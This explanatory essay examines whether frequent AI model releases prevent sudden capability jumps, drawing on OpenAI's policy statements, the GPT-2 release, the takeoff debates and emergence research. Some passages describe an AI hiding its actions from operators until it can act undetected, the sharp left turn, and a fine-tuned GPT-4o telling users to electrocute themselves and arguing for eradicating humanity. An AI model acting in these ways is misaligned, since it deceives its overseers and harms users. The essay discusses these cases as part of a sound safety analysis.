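# Do frequent, small AI model releases prevent sudden jumps in capability?

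## The claim that frequent releases prevent sudden jumps

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing a series of AI models early, studying how people use them, and applying the lessons to the next one. Its best-known advocate is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which argues that many modest releases give people, governments and safety researchers time to adjust, while a single large release after years of secret work would give them none. The argument matters more now that releases have sped up. OpenAI took two to three years to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and about as long again to reach GPT-5, but in 2026 the leading developers release a flagship model every few weeks. Critics doubt that more frequent releases make the underlying progress any smoother.

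### Models, releases and trends

An AI model is a program that a developer trains by using software to adjust millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the program handles its training data well. A release makes a version of the model available outside the company through a chat product, a paid interface for programmers, or a downloadable file of parameters. A developer's release cadence is how often it releases models. Developers also use models within their own companies, either before releasing them or without releasing them at all. Because of this internal deployment, a capability may exist well before the public first sees it.

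A generation is a model that its developer presents as a major successor, as GPT-4 was to GPT-3. A point release is an update within a generation, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The difference is a matter of naming. The launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, has the subtitle "A new generation of intelligence", but no test determines when a model gets a new whole number. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 is "probably coming sometime this summer"* reports an exchange from June 2025, shortly before GPT-5 came out, in which the podcast host Andrew Mayne asked Altman whether a user could tell GPT-5 from a really good GPT-4.5. Altman said not necessarily, since the company could keep improving GPT-4.5 and at some point call the result GPT-5.

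Comparing models therefore requires a measure that doesn't depend on their names. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing software faults, with a rule for scoring the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models of the older type gained 6 points a year.

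A step is the difference in measured capability between one release and the one before it. A jump is a step that puts a model well above the trend fitted to its predecessors. The size of a jump is easiest to understand as the number of months the trend would have taken to reach the same score. This is (*s* − *T*)/*b*, where *s* is the model's score, *T* is the value of the trend line on the release date and *b* is the line's slope per month. If the trend rises 14 points a year, *b* is about 1.17, so a model that scores 3.5 points above the line is three months ahead.

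Epoch AI scores OpenAI's reasoning model o1, from December 2024, at 142.67 and o3, from April 2025, at 147.06. That gain of about 4.4 points is close to the 4.6 or so expected from four months at the trend's pace, so o3 was not a jump relative to o1. The measurement is coarse, though. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for o3 runs from 145.34 to 148.51, a range equal to nearly three months of progress. A lead of a month or two over the trend could therefore be noise, and so could the entire gain of a point release that comes a few weeks after its predecessor.

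AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* also measured surprise in units of time, but outside AI. It collected 21 candidate cases from the history of technology and measured how many years early the progress appeared in each. It called 10 to 100 years of progress at once moderate, and more than 100 years large. A jump of a few months is tiny by comparison, and it deserves attention only because AI changes so much in a year.

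To measure a discontinuity, AI Impacts (2019) takes the years of expected progress an advance represents and subtracts the years since the last data point. By this measure, a field that stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress at once has no discontinuity. Suppose a company's models improve exactly on Epoch's trend and the company publishes one every three years. Each release would add 42 ECI points, nearly ten times the step from o1 to o3. This would shock the public even though progress stayed on trend. Monthly releases would cut the same progress into steps of little more than one point. Release frequency therefore determines the size of the steps between published models, but it is much less clear whether it affects jumps above the trend.

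### OpenAI's case

OpenAI explained its reasoning in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an essay published in February 2023, shortly before GPT-4. OpenAI defined AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It observed that ideas that seem right in theory often play out strangely in practice, and that most expert predictions about AI had so far been wrong. It concluded that it had to learn by deploying weaker versions first, to avoid "one shot to get it right" situations. A gradual transition would also let people experience the benefits and harms for themselves, and give economies time to adapt and governments time to regulate while the stakes were relatively low.

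Two passages in the same essay limit its argument for starting to practise early. OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. It also wrote that AI able to accelerate its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that it expected even a transition with a slow start to go fast in its final stages.

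By March 2024, Altman was wondering whether the policy had worked. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Fridman told him that progress looked like a series of leaps from the outside. Altman said it felt "pretty continuous" to him. He said that AI and surprise don't go together, and that OpenAI aimed to avoid "shock updates to the world". If people still saw leaps, he said, OpenAI was somehow missing the mark and should perhaps release even more iteratively, including with GPT-5. He admitted that he had no worked-out answer, and that people, including those at OpenAI, like milestones.

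Eleven months later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5* that GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model without built-in reasoning and that GPT-5 would merge the GPT line with reasoning models such as o1 and o3. Under that plan, the public would already have had access to much of what GPT-5 could do through earlier models.

OpenAI's fullest statement followed in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In such a "discontinuous world", a developer can only practice for that moment, and it learns about safety by treating current systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI now saw the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. In this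 "continuous world", the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI added reservations here too. If risks became unacceptable, it said it might test models only in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself. For such trade-offs, it pointed to its Preparedness Framework, which is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules on which capabilities require which tests and safeguards. It also described insights from earlier models or different training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future models.

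The texts contain two different arguments. In the 2023 essay and Altman's interview, releasing models in small increments makes the transition gradual. In the 2025 statement, the technology already progresses gradually, and frequent deployment is the sensible response. The 2025 argument is more modest, and it gives no reason to think that frequent releases prevent jumps. If progress is continuous, there is no jump to prevent, and if it is discontinuous, OpenAI's own reasoning implies that outsized caution is needed.

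*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, also criticizes the word "continuous." In forecasting, it points out, progress is continuous when a new observation fits the trend extrapolated from past data, however fast that trend is. OpenAI itself expected AGI's transformative effects to begin within a few years, and the world afterwards to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. The reply objects that being able to predict an upheaval does not make it safe. This seems right as far as it goes, because a trend line can be straight and still climb faster than legislatures can act. OpenAI could answer that it values the chance to learn at each point on the line, but how much that helps depends on how quickly people learn.

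### The GPT-2 release and the dispute over it

In the 2025 statement, OpenAI gave its own handling of GPT-2 as an example of discontinuous thinking. It announced the language model in February 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the full model and released a much smaller one, as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to give the field more time to discuss the implications.

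In May OpenAI gave the approach a name. Staged release, as it defined the term, is the gradual release of a family of models over time, so that people can assess them and evaluate the effects after each stage. The first version had 117 million parameters. One with 345 million came out in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. (OpenAI's later posts put the two smallest at 124 and 355 million.)

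Researchers at four institutions studied GPT-2 between its staged releases under agreements with OpenAI, and in November OpenAI reported what some of them had found. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and they gave the medium model 6.07, the large one 6.72 and the full one 6.91. A centre for the study of extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The Cornell results tipped OpenAI towards releasing the full model, because the last increase, 0.19 points, seemed small. However, the Cornell team had measured only how credible readers found the text.

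The time OpenAI gained was limited in any case. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that one independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced he would publish his copy in defiance of the company.

Six years later OpenAI described its handling of the GPT-2 release as the outsized caution suited to a discontinuous world. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research and a co-author of the May 2019 update, disagreed. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his posts. He wrote that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since the company released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. When he addressed how much of the caution rested on the belief that AGI would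 arrive suddenly, he wrote "None of it". He suspected that the new account was meant to shift the burden of proof, so that anyone with a worry would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger and the company would otherwise "just keep shipping".

The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage's account of OpenAI's motive. The February announcement lists malicious uses of a text generator and doesn't mention a sudden arrival of AGI. The Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) also describes the staged release as an attempt to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, which is close to OpenAI's current case for iterative deployment. Brundage's account of the method is a little too simple. In February OpenAI withheld the model and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the stages in May, which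 MIT Technology Review described in 2019 as a revision of the company's stance.

It is harder to say whether the caution was excessive. There may have been no visible misuse because the model was too weak to be worth misusing, or because the precaution worked. In a retrospective that Willison quotes, Jack Clark, another co-author of the GPT-2 announcement, warns against letting imagined future risks justify policy in the present. He still stands by the 2019 recommendation that governments monitor the spread and capabilities of AI.

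Brundage equates the two policies, but they also differ in a way that matters for jumps. OpenAI had the full GPT-2 before the first stage, and the stages only released a finished gain in portions. If that gain was a jump, it had already happened inside the company. Under iterative deployment, the later models don't yet exist when the earlier ones are released, so developers can use what they learn from the earlier ones to shape them. Staging can keep public steps small even if progress inside the lab is abrupt, so small public steps are weak evidence that the lab's own progress is smooth.

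### Four claims in one

The claim that frequent releases prevent sudden jumps breaks into four parts, and evidence for any one of them leaves the other three open:

- (a) Frequent releases make public steps small.
- (b) Progress inside the companies is smooth enough for that to last.
- (c) Society uses the intervals to adapt.
- (d) Safety lessons from one model carry over to the next.

Part (a) follows almost by arithmetic if progress keeps to a trend, as the comparison of publishing every three years with publishing monthly shows. It fails if a developer releases trivial updates often and saves its large gains for one release, so testing it requires a record of release dates and scores.

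The case depends most on (b), for which the public evidence is weakest. Altman has said that progress felt continuous, but he has a stake in the matter. In the same interview he suggested a mechanism, which he credited to his colleague Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI, he said, multiplies 200 medium-sized things together into one giant thing. Many medium-sized improvements should produce fairly smooth progress if the company releases them as they come, but they would arrive together if it saved them for a single training run. OpenAI also expects a fast final stage, which is hard to reconcile with (b). If (a) holds and (b) does not, the public will see a series of small steps right up to the jump.

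Part (c) depends on people outside the companies having time to study each release. GPT-2's partners had nine months and four sizes of one model. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. If flagship models come out every few weeks, the next one can arrive before anyone has finished studying the last.

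Part (d) depends on how much successive models resemble each other. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warns of phase changes between models, after which old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. OpenAI already faced this problem when it wrote its statement in March 2025, in which it described its reasoning models as a new paradigm and said it wanted to learn from people's use of them how to make them safe. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may also expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers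 have fully mitigated them.

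## Arguments about what release timing can change

The average step between two releases equals the rate of progress multiplied by the interval between them. Suppose a company's best models gain 15 points a year on an index like Epoch AI's, close to the 14 that Epoch has measured. If the company releases a model every 73 days, its five releases a year add an average of 3.0 points each. If it releases one every 18 days, its roughly twenty releases add an average of 0.74 points each. The total gain over the year is 15 points in both cases.

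That calculation assumes that progress arrives evenly. Now suppose researchers find a better training method, and the company's internal models gain 6 points at once on top of the usual progress. The next release carries the whole gain, whatever the schedule:

| Interval between releases | Ordinary step | Step that includes the sudden gain | Average wait before the public gets the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
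| 73 days | 3.0 points | 9.0 points | about 36 days |
| 18 days | 0.74 points | 6.74 points | 9 days |

On both schedules, the sudden 6-point gain puts the new model 4.8 months ahead of the trend of 15 points a year. The shorter interval brings the gain to the public about four weeks sooner and makes it easier to notice, because the step between releases is nine times its usual size instead of three times.

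The company can keep its public steps small only by holding back some of the gain or publishing weakened versions. If it releases every 18 days and limits each step to 1.5 points, each release reduces the surplus by 0.76 points. Eliminating the 6-point surplus takes eight releases, or more than four months, during which the company's own staff can use the full model.

Release timing could still matter more than this arithmetic implies if large sudden gains are too rare to worry about, or if the timing of releases speeds up or slows down research.

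### Whether progress comes in lumps

The best-known argument against expecting large jumps in AI capability is in the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI. Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI that far surpasses people. Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* calls it slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as the successor to Robin Hanson, an economist who defended gradual progress in an earlier debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

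Christiano assumes that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. It would already be enormously valuable, so companies would have a strong incentive to build and sell it. He argues that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train a weaker one that would still transform it, and earned huge profits in between. He also expects leaps mainly in neglected fields, where a newcomer with a large budget can overtake a few hobbyists. He thinks that by the time AI becomes transformative, companies will have spent so much on it that few easy gains will remain.

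Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because chimpanzees are biologically close to us but have far less effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, and that a quality can change abruptly when nothing is optimising for it. AI developers do optimise for usefulness, so he expects it to improve more steadily.

Yudkowsky replied to the essay point by point in 2021, then debated Christiano live. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), they agree that powerful systems have precursors, but Yudkowsky denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He says that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the best human Go players, added little to existing methods but still broke the trend in computer Go. He also says that nobody ran a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas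 and a tenth of its transactions.

Yudkowsky's sharpest example is the nuclear chain reaction, in which the neutrons from one round of fission set off the next. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons for each old one. After 10,000 rounds at a factor of 0.999, about one neutron in 22,000 is left, but at 1.001 there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. That 0.2% increase turns a reaction that dies out into one that explodes. He expects AI that improves AI to have a similar threshold, so a mediocre self-improver might come only a month or an hour before a great one.

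The reactor is an example of smooth inputs producing abrupt results, but it doesn't establish that AI research has a similar threshold. Christiano replies that human researchers are already improving AI. When AI starts to contribute, its share adds to theirs and gradually overtakes it, so the curve of progress bends upwards at the crossover without jumping. I find no decisive answer from Yudkowsky in the transcript, though he disputes that anyone can measure "real actual AI progress" well enough to draw the curve.

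Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what to compare. Yudkowsky said that Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, had "popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level. He said he was comparing it with earlier products, not with the prototypes in OpenAI's lab. Christiano saw continuous improvement as models grew, and considered the first demonstration too weak to be of much use. Both can be right, because products can jump in capability while the prototypes behind them improve steadily. More frequent releases would have removed that kind of jump. They would do less to address Yudkowsky's main worry, since he expects the prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale when the danger comes.

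Christiano and Yudkowsky did both forecast whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad by 2025. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, on the prediction-market site Manifold, gives Christiano's probability as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as over 16%. In 2025 Google and OpenAI announced experimental models that had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. That result favours Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by about two to one. However, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. AI mathematics had improved faster than Christiano expected, but the medal did not reflect a sudden jump in capability.

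### Breaks in past technologies

Past technologies provide a rough base rate for sudden jumps. AI Impacts examined 38 measures of technological progress and found that 12, or 32%, had at least one clear break worth more than a century of earlier progress. Such breaks made up 1.4% of new data points and 14% of total progress. AI Impacts chose measures it suspected of having breaks, so these figures are closer to an upper bound than an average. Among the AI measures, chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018 had no break worth even ten years of earlier progress, and neither did image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a major contest in 2012.

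The causes of sudden jumps are more useful here than their frequency. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liners. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, only slightly ahead of the trend for ships, but its range was far short of the 1,600 miles required. Planes gained both speed and range over the next sixteen years, and once they could cross the ocean, all the gains in speed showed up in transatlantic travel at once.

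Intercontinental missiles broke the record for the same reason in 1957, and Grace says that someone who followed the speed and range of rockets could plausibly have forecast the jump. Frequent AI releases might similarly let outsiders foresee a model crossing a threshold, such as completing a whole job without help, though they would not prevent it. This would work only if outsiders tracked the ability that matters and the published models were close to the internal ones.

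Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the curve that analysts fit. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accelerates towards infinity, which fits the warships' growth better. Christiano expects AI to follow this kind of accelerating curve, so he might consider a model well above a straight line to be on trend.

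### Safety methods that fail at the jump

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, worries about what he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to generalise to many new fields at once, but its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the aims its developers intend, will not generalise with them. The methods that had kept earlier models aligned would then fail just as the system became dangerous.

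Altman showed Soares a draft of OpenAI's 2023 essay, and Soares published his comments on it. He wrote that continuous deployment would not smooth out the sharp changes he expects, and that these changes have almost nothing to do with a company's release policy. The draft said that deploying weaker systems would "avoid" having one shot to get it right. Soares objected, and the published essay says "minimize" instead. He also suspected that the policy was a rationalisation for the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. He added that developers could learn about their systems by studying how they work internally, which requires no public release.

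Soares said he was recording a disagreement there, not arguing for it. If he is right, a long run of safe releases is poor evidence of safety, because he also expects the early ones to go well. Yudkowsky describes one way this could happen. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would do nothing, because it would expect its operators to catch it, while one that could hide everything would act. The operators would see no small offence before the large one, however many models they had released and observed.

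Mowshowitz stands between Soares and OpenAI. He supports iterative deployment "at the current margins" with proper precautions, and thinks it can be great only if the developer uses it in part to work out when to stop. By his informal count, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research, OpenAI's research-report tool, may all have been sudden changes in what AI could do, which would mean the policy did not prevent every leap. He also separates open deployment, in which anyone can download the model, from closed deployment, in which the company runs it and can switch it off. A company that discovers an unexpected jump after a closed release can still limit the damage.

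### Smooth progress can outrun adaptation

Christiano's own scenario shows how steep a continuous curve can be. In the 2021 exchange, he imagined AI that doubles the speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, the one after that three, and so on. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, any number of them fits within 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months, and the curve has no break during that year.

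Release schedules cannot keep up with this acceleration for long. Nine months after the first doubling, research would run at eight times its original speed. If the index rose in proportion, it would gain 120 points a year, and releases 18 days apart would each add 5.9 points, as much as the sudden gain in the earlier example. To keep each step at 0.74 points, the company would need to release a model about every two days, and nobody outside it could study one before the next arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* likewise objects to the vocabulary, since a takeoff that counts as slow can still be fast.

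Effects on society may also be more abrupt than progress in the technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part grows faster but starts very small, it hardly affects total output until it is about to dominate. Mowshowitz mentions another way this could happen. If a person must still do a tenth of a job, AI can speed it up at most tenfold, and if that share falls to a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundredfold. Once AI can do the last piece, the limit disappears, even though the last improvement in the AI may have been no larger than the one before.

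People who prefer a slow takeoff usually want the extra time for specific work. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that safety researchers would understand the threat better and that concern would spread through society, and that this spread might multiply the work on the problem by a factor of hundreds. Yudkowsky doubts that institutions would use the time. He points to Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves while regulators kept working slowly and governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories.

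In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a release policy designed for adaptation. A company would release one model, then wait until society had fully adapted and alignment researchers had learned all they could before releasing the next. OpenAI instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander's policy would probably mean fewer releases, each with a larger step in capability unless the company also slowed its research.

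### Backlogs and races

Defenders of frequent releases reply that waiting creates a backlog of improvements that all arrive in the next release. Competition limits how large that backlog can grow. Alexander noted that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within a few months of OpenAI's. If rivals are four months behind, a company can hold back about 5 points before one of them releases an equally good model.

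Another version of the argument is that a future AI might find many undiscovered algorithmic improvements at once and make itself far more capable before anyone noticed. The supply of computing hardware grows slowly and visibly because new data centres are expensive, but better algorithms can very quickly increase what existing hardware can do. On this view, it is safer for researchers to find those improvements now. OpenAI used this reasoning in its 2023 essay to argue for starting the transition early. The argument supports doing the research sooner, but a company could do that without releasing any models.

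Christiano told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. A long refusal would let the potential gains pile up. Using the models inside the companies would be enough to prevent this.

Alexander was sceptical of trading time now for time later. Leads over rivals had not lasted, and the alignment researchers he spoke to already had enough work to do on existing models. The plan also requires companies that are racing today to become cautious when the stakes rise.

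The opposing argument is that releases speed up the whole field. Mowshowitz calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" that brought a massive increase in AI use, interest and spending. Competitors can also train their own systems on a published model's outputs, and companies that release models as soon as they are ready put pressure on everyone else to do the same. Alexander cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the estimated arrival of superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031. That would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, though he thought the forecasters had overreacted.

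A race can shorten the time available even as the public steps shrink. Suppose that moving from a release every 73 days to one every 18 days raises the rate of progress from 15 points a year to 20. Each release then adds 0.99 points instead of 3.0, but 60 points of progress take three years instead of four. Neither Alexander nor Mowshowitz measures how much an extra release adds to the rate. The effect was probably largest for ChatGPT, which showed investors a market they had not known about, and is probably much smaller for a minor model update in a year with many other releases.

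### Slowing the rate itself

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes calls from the leading AI labs, or at least some of their employees, to change the rate of progress directly by "pacing the frontier", the slogan of an open letter. Siegler compares the situation in August 2026 to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake, but he notes that the AI companies had no formal agreement. He also lists less flattering explanations for their restraint, including a wish to shut out competitors, a need to control spending, and a shortage of computing power.

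The measures under discussion affect either the interval between releases or the rate of improvement. The White House planned to vet frontier models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body to test them. Both plans would lengthen the interval, and each public step would grow if companies kept improving their models during the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had also held back finished models, which has the same effect. OpenAI's pause in developing some of its models reduces the rate of improvement.

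In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". The news agency ANI, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), reported that he proposed outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier.

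Halving the rate of progress to 7.5 points a year would halve the ordinary step between releases on any schedule. It would also double the time society has to absorb a given amount of progress, which more frequent releases cannot do. It would not break up a sudden gain of 6 points. A pause also carries the risk described in the backlog argument, because a company that stops training for six months while its data centres grow can restart with far more computing power than it had. OpenAI's 2023 essay suggested that the most advanced developers might one day agree to limit how fast the computing power behind new models grows, which would address that problem if they all complied. Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to embedded evaluators, which OpenAI promised to match. Evaluators can report how fast a company is moving, but the commitment does not oblige either company to slow down.

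## Experiments on whether small changes have small effects

A series of small releases gives people useful warning only if small changes to a model cause small changes in its behavior. Christiano expects this to hold in most cases, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to fail in the cases that matter most. Researchers can test a version of the question on language models by changing one thing, such as the number of parameters or a few thousand training examples, and measuring what else changes.

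### Abilities that appear at a certain size

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and its loss measures how far off its predictions are. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power. But Ganguli and colleagues found that performance on individual tasks often improves abruptly, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

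In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, until the version with 13 billion parameters scored far above chance. Google's LaMDA did the same at 68 billion. On a test about the meaning of words in context, even the GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the reason. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters without any major change of design.

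The PaLM model that passed used roughly ten times the training computation of the next smaller version, so the graph cannot show whether the ability would have appeared gradually at sizes in between.

Wei and colleagues also recognized that scoring might be part of the explanation. A test that accepts only the exact answer gives no credit to a model that gets four out of five digits right. On six of their tasks, the loss kept improving among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where a model picks one label and cannot be partly right.

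*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that apparent sudden jumps in capability come mainly from how models are scored. The researchers kept the models' outputs fixed and changed the metric. In their work on addition, Quanta Magazine reports, larger models got more and more of the digits right, and the sudden jump became a steady climb. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. Other scientists told Quanta that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

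### Thirty-two steps in a row

Many real tasks are all-or-nothing, so changing the metric doesn't remove the abruptness for people who depend on the result. Suppose a model must get all 32 steps of a task right (the UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network attack of that length) and succeeds at each step independently with probability *p*. It then completes the task with probability *p*³².

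| Reliability per step | Average steps completed before the first failure | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19.4% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52.4% |

When a model's reliability on each step, *p*, rises from 90% to 95% and then to 98%, its chance of finishing a 32-step task rises from 3.4% to 19% and then to 52%. Raising *p* by one percent of its value multiplies the chance of finishing by 1.01³², or about 1.37. Someone who needs the job done at the first attempt would find the model at 90% useless and the one at 98% worth paying for. An attacker who can keep retrying would find the model useful sooner, because twenty independent attempts at 3.4% have an even chance of producing at least one success.

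Frequent releases do help with this kind of abruptness. If a model's error rate per step halves every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, its chance of finishing a 32-step task rises from 3.4% to 19.4% to 44.5%. If a company releases one model at the start and another two years later, the public sees a jump of 41 percentage points. With monthly releases, the average increase would be less than two points. An outsider who scored the steps separately could have forecast the whole curve.

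The forecast assumes that all the steps are alike. A model that handles 31 steps with 99% reliability each but cannot do the remaining one has zero chance of finishing, however much it improves on the others. If the next version is also 99% reliable on the missing step, its chance rises to 72.5%. In this case, the jump is as large with monthly releases as with yearly ones.

### Breaks that better scoring does not remove

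Research since 2023 suggests that some sudden jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports three measures of model performance on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval: accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. All three began to improve only after the loss had fallen below a certain level.

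Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a way to reconcile the two camps. They trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting values on addition problems of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models split into those that had learnt a method that works on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. The split remained when the researchers scored the models on a continuous measure, the largest error on any one piece of the answer, instead of on exact answers.

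The experiments did show one abrupt threshold. Successful runs first appeared when the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Only larger models succeeded in most runs, so training a single model at each size would have put the threshold too high.

The same pattern appeared in real language models. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 80 times and continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions were 5% of the mixture, nearly every copy scored about zero. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around or above the level of guessing. A model three times the size consistently reached that level on the 10% mixture.

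This matters for releases because a developer cannot afford to train a flagship 80 times. The odds that a model acquires some ability may rise steadily from one release to the next, but each finished model either has the ability or lacks it, so the public sees a jump whose timing is partly luck. However, the experiments used very small models, and nobody has published a comparable set of repeated runs at the scale of a commercial flagship.

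Specialists have not settled whether models gain capabilities suddenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in small models and likens them to the advances seen in GPT-3, while the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested. The way models were scored probably explains many of the steepest graphs of 2022, but it cannot explain jumps that remain when performance is measured on a continuous scale.

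### Narrow training with broad effects

A developer can also update a model without making it larger, by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far beyond what the examples cover. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for the eradication of humanity.

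Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that its size depends heavily on the questions. Betley's team counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight questions it had selected, but 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish did not count. In a control experiment, the team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the examples mattered more than the code.

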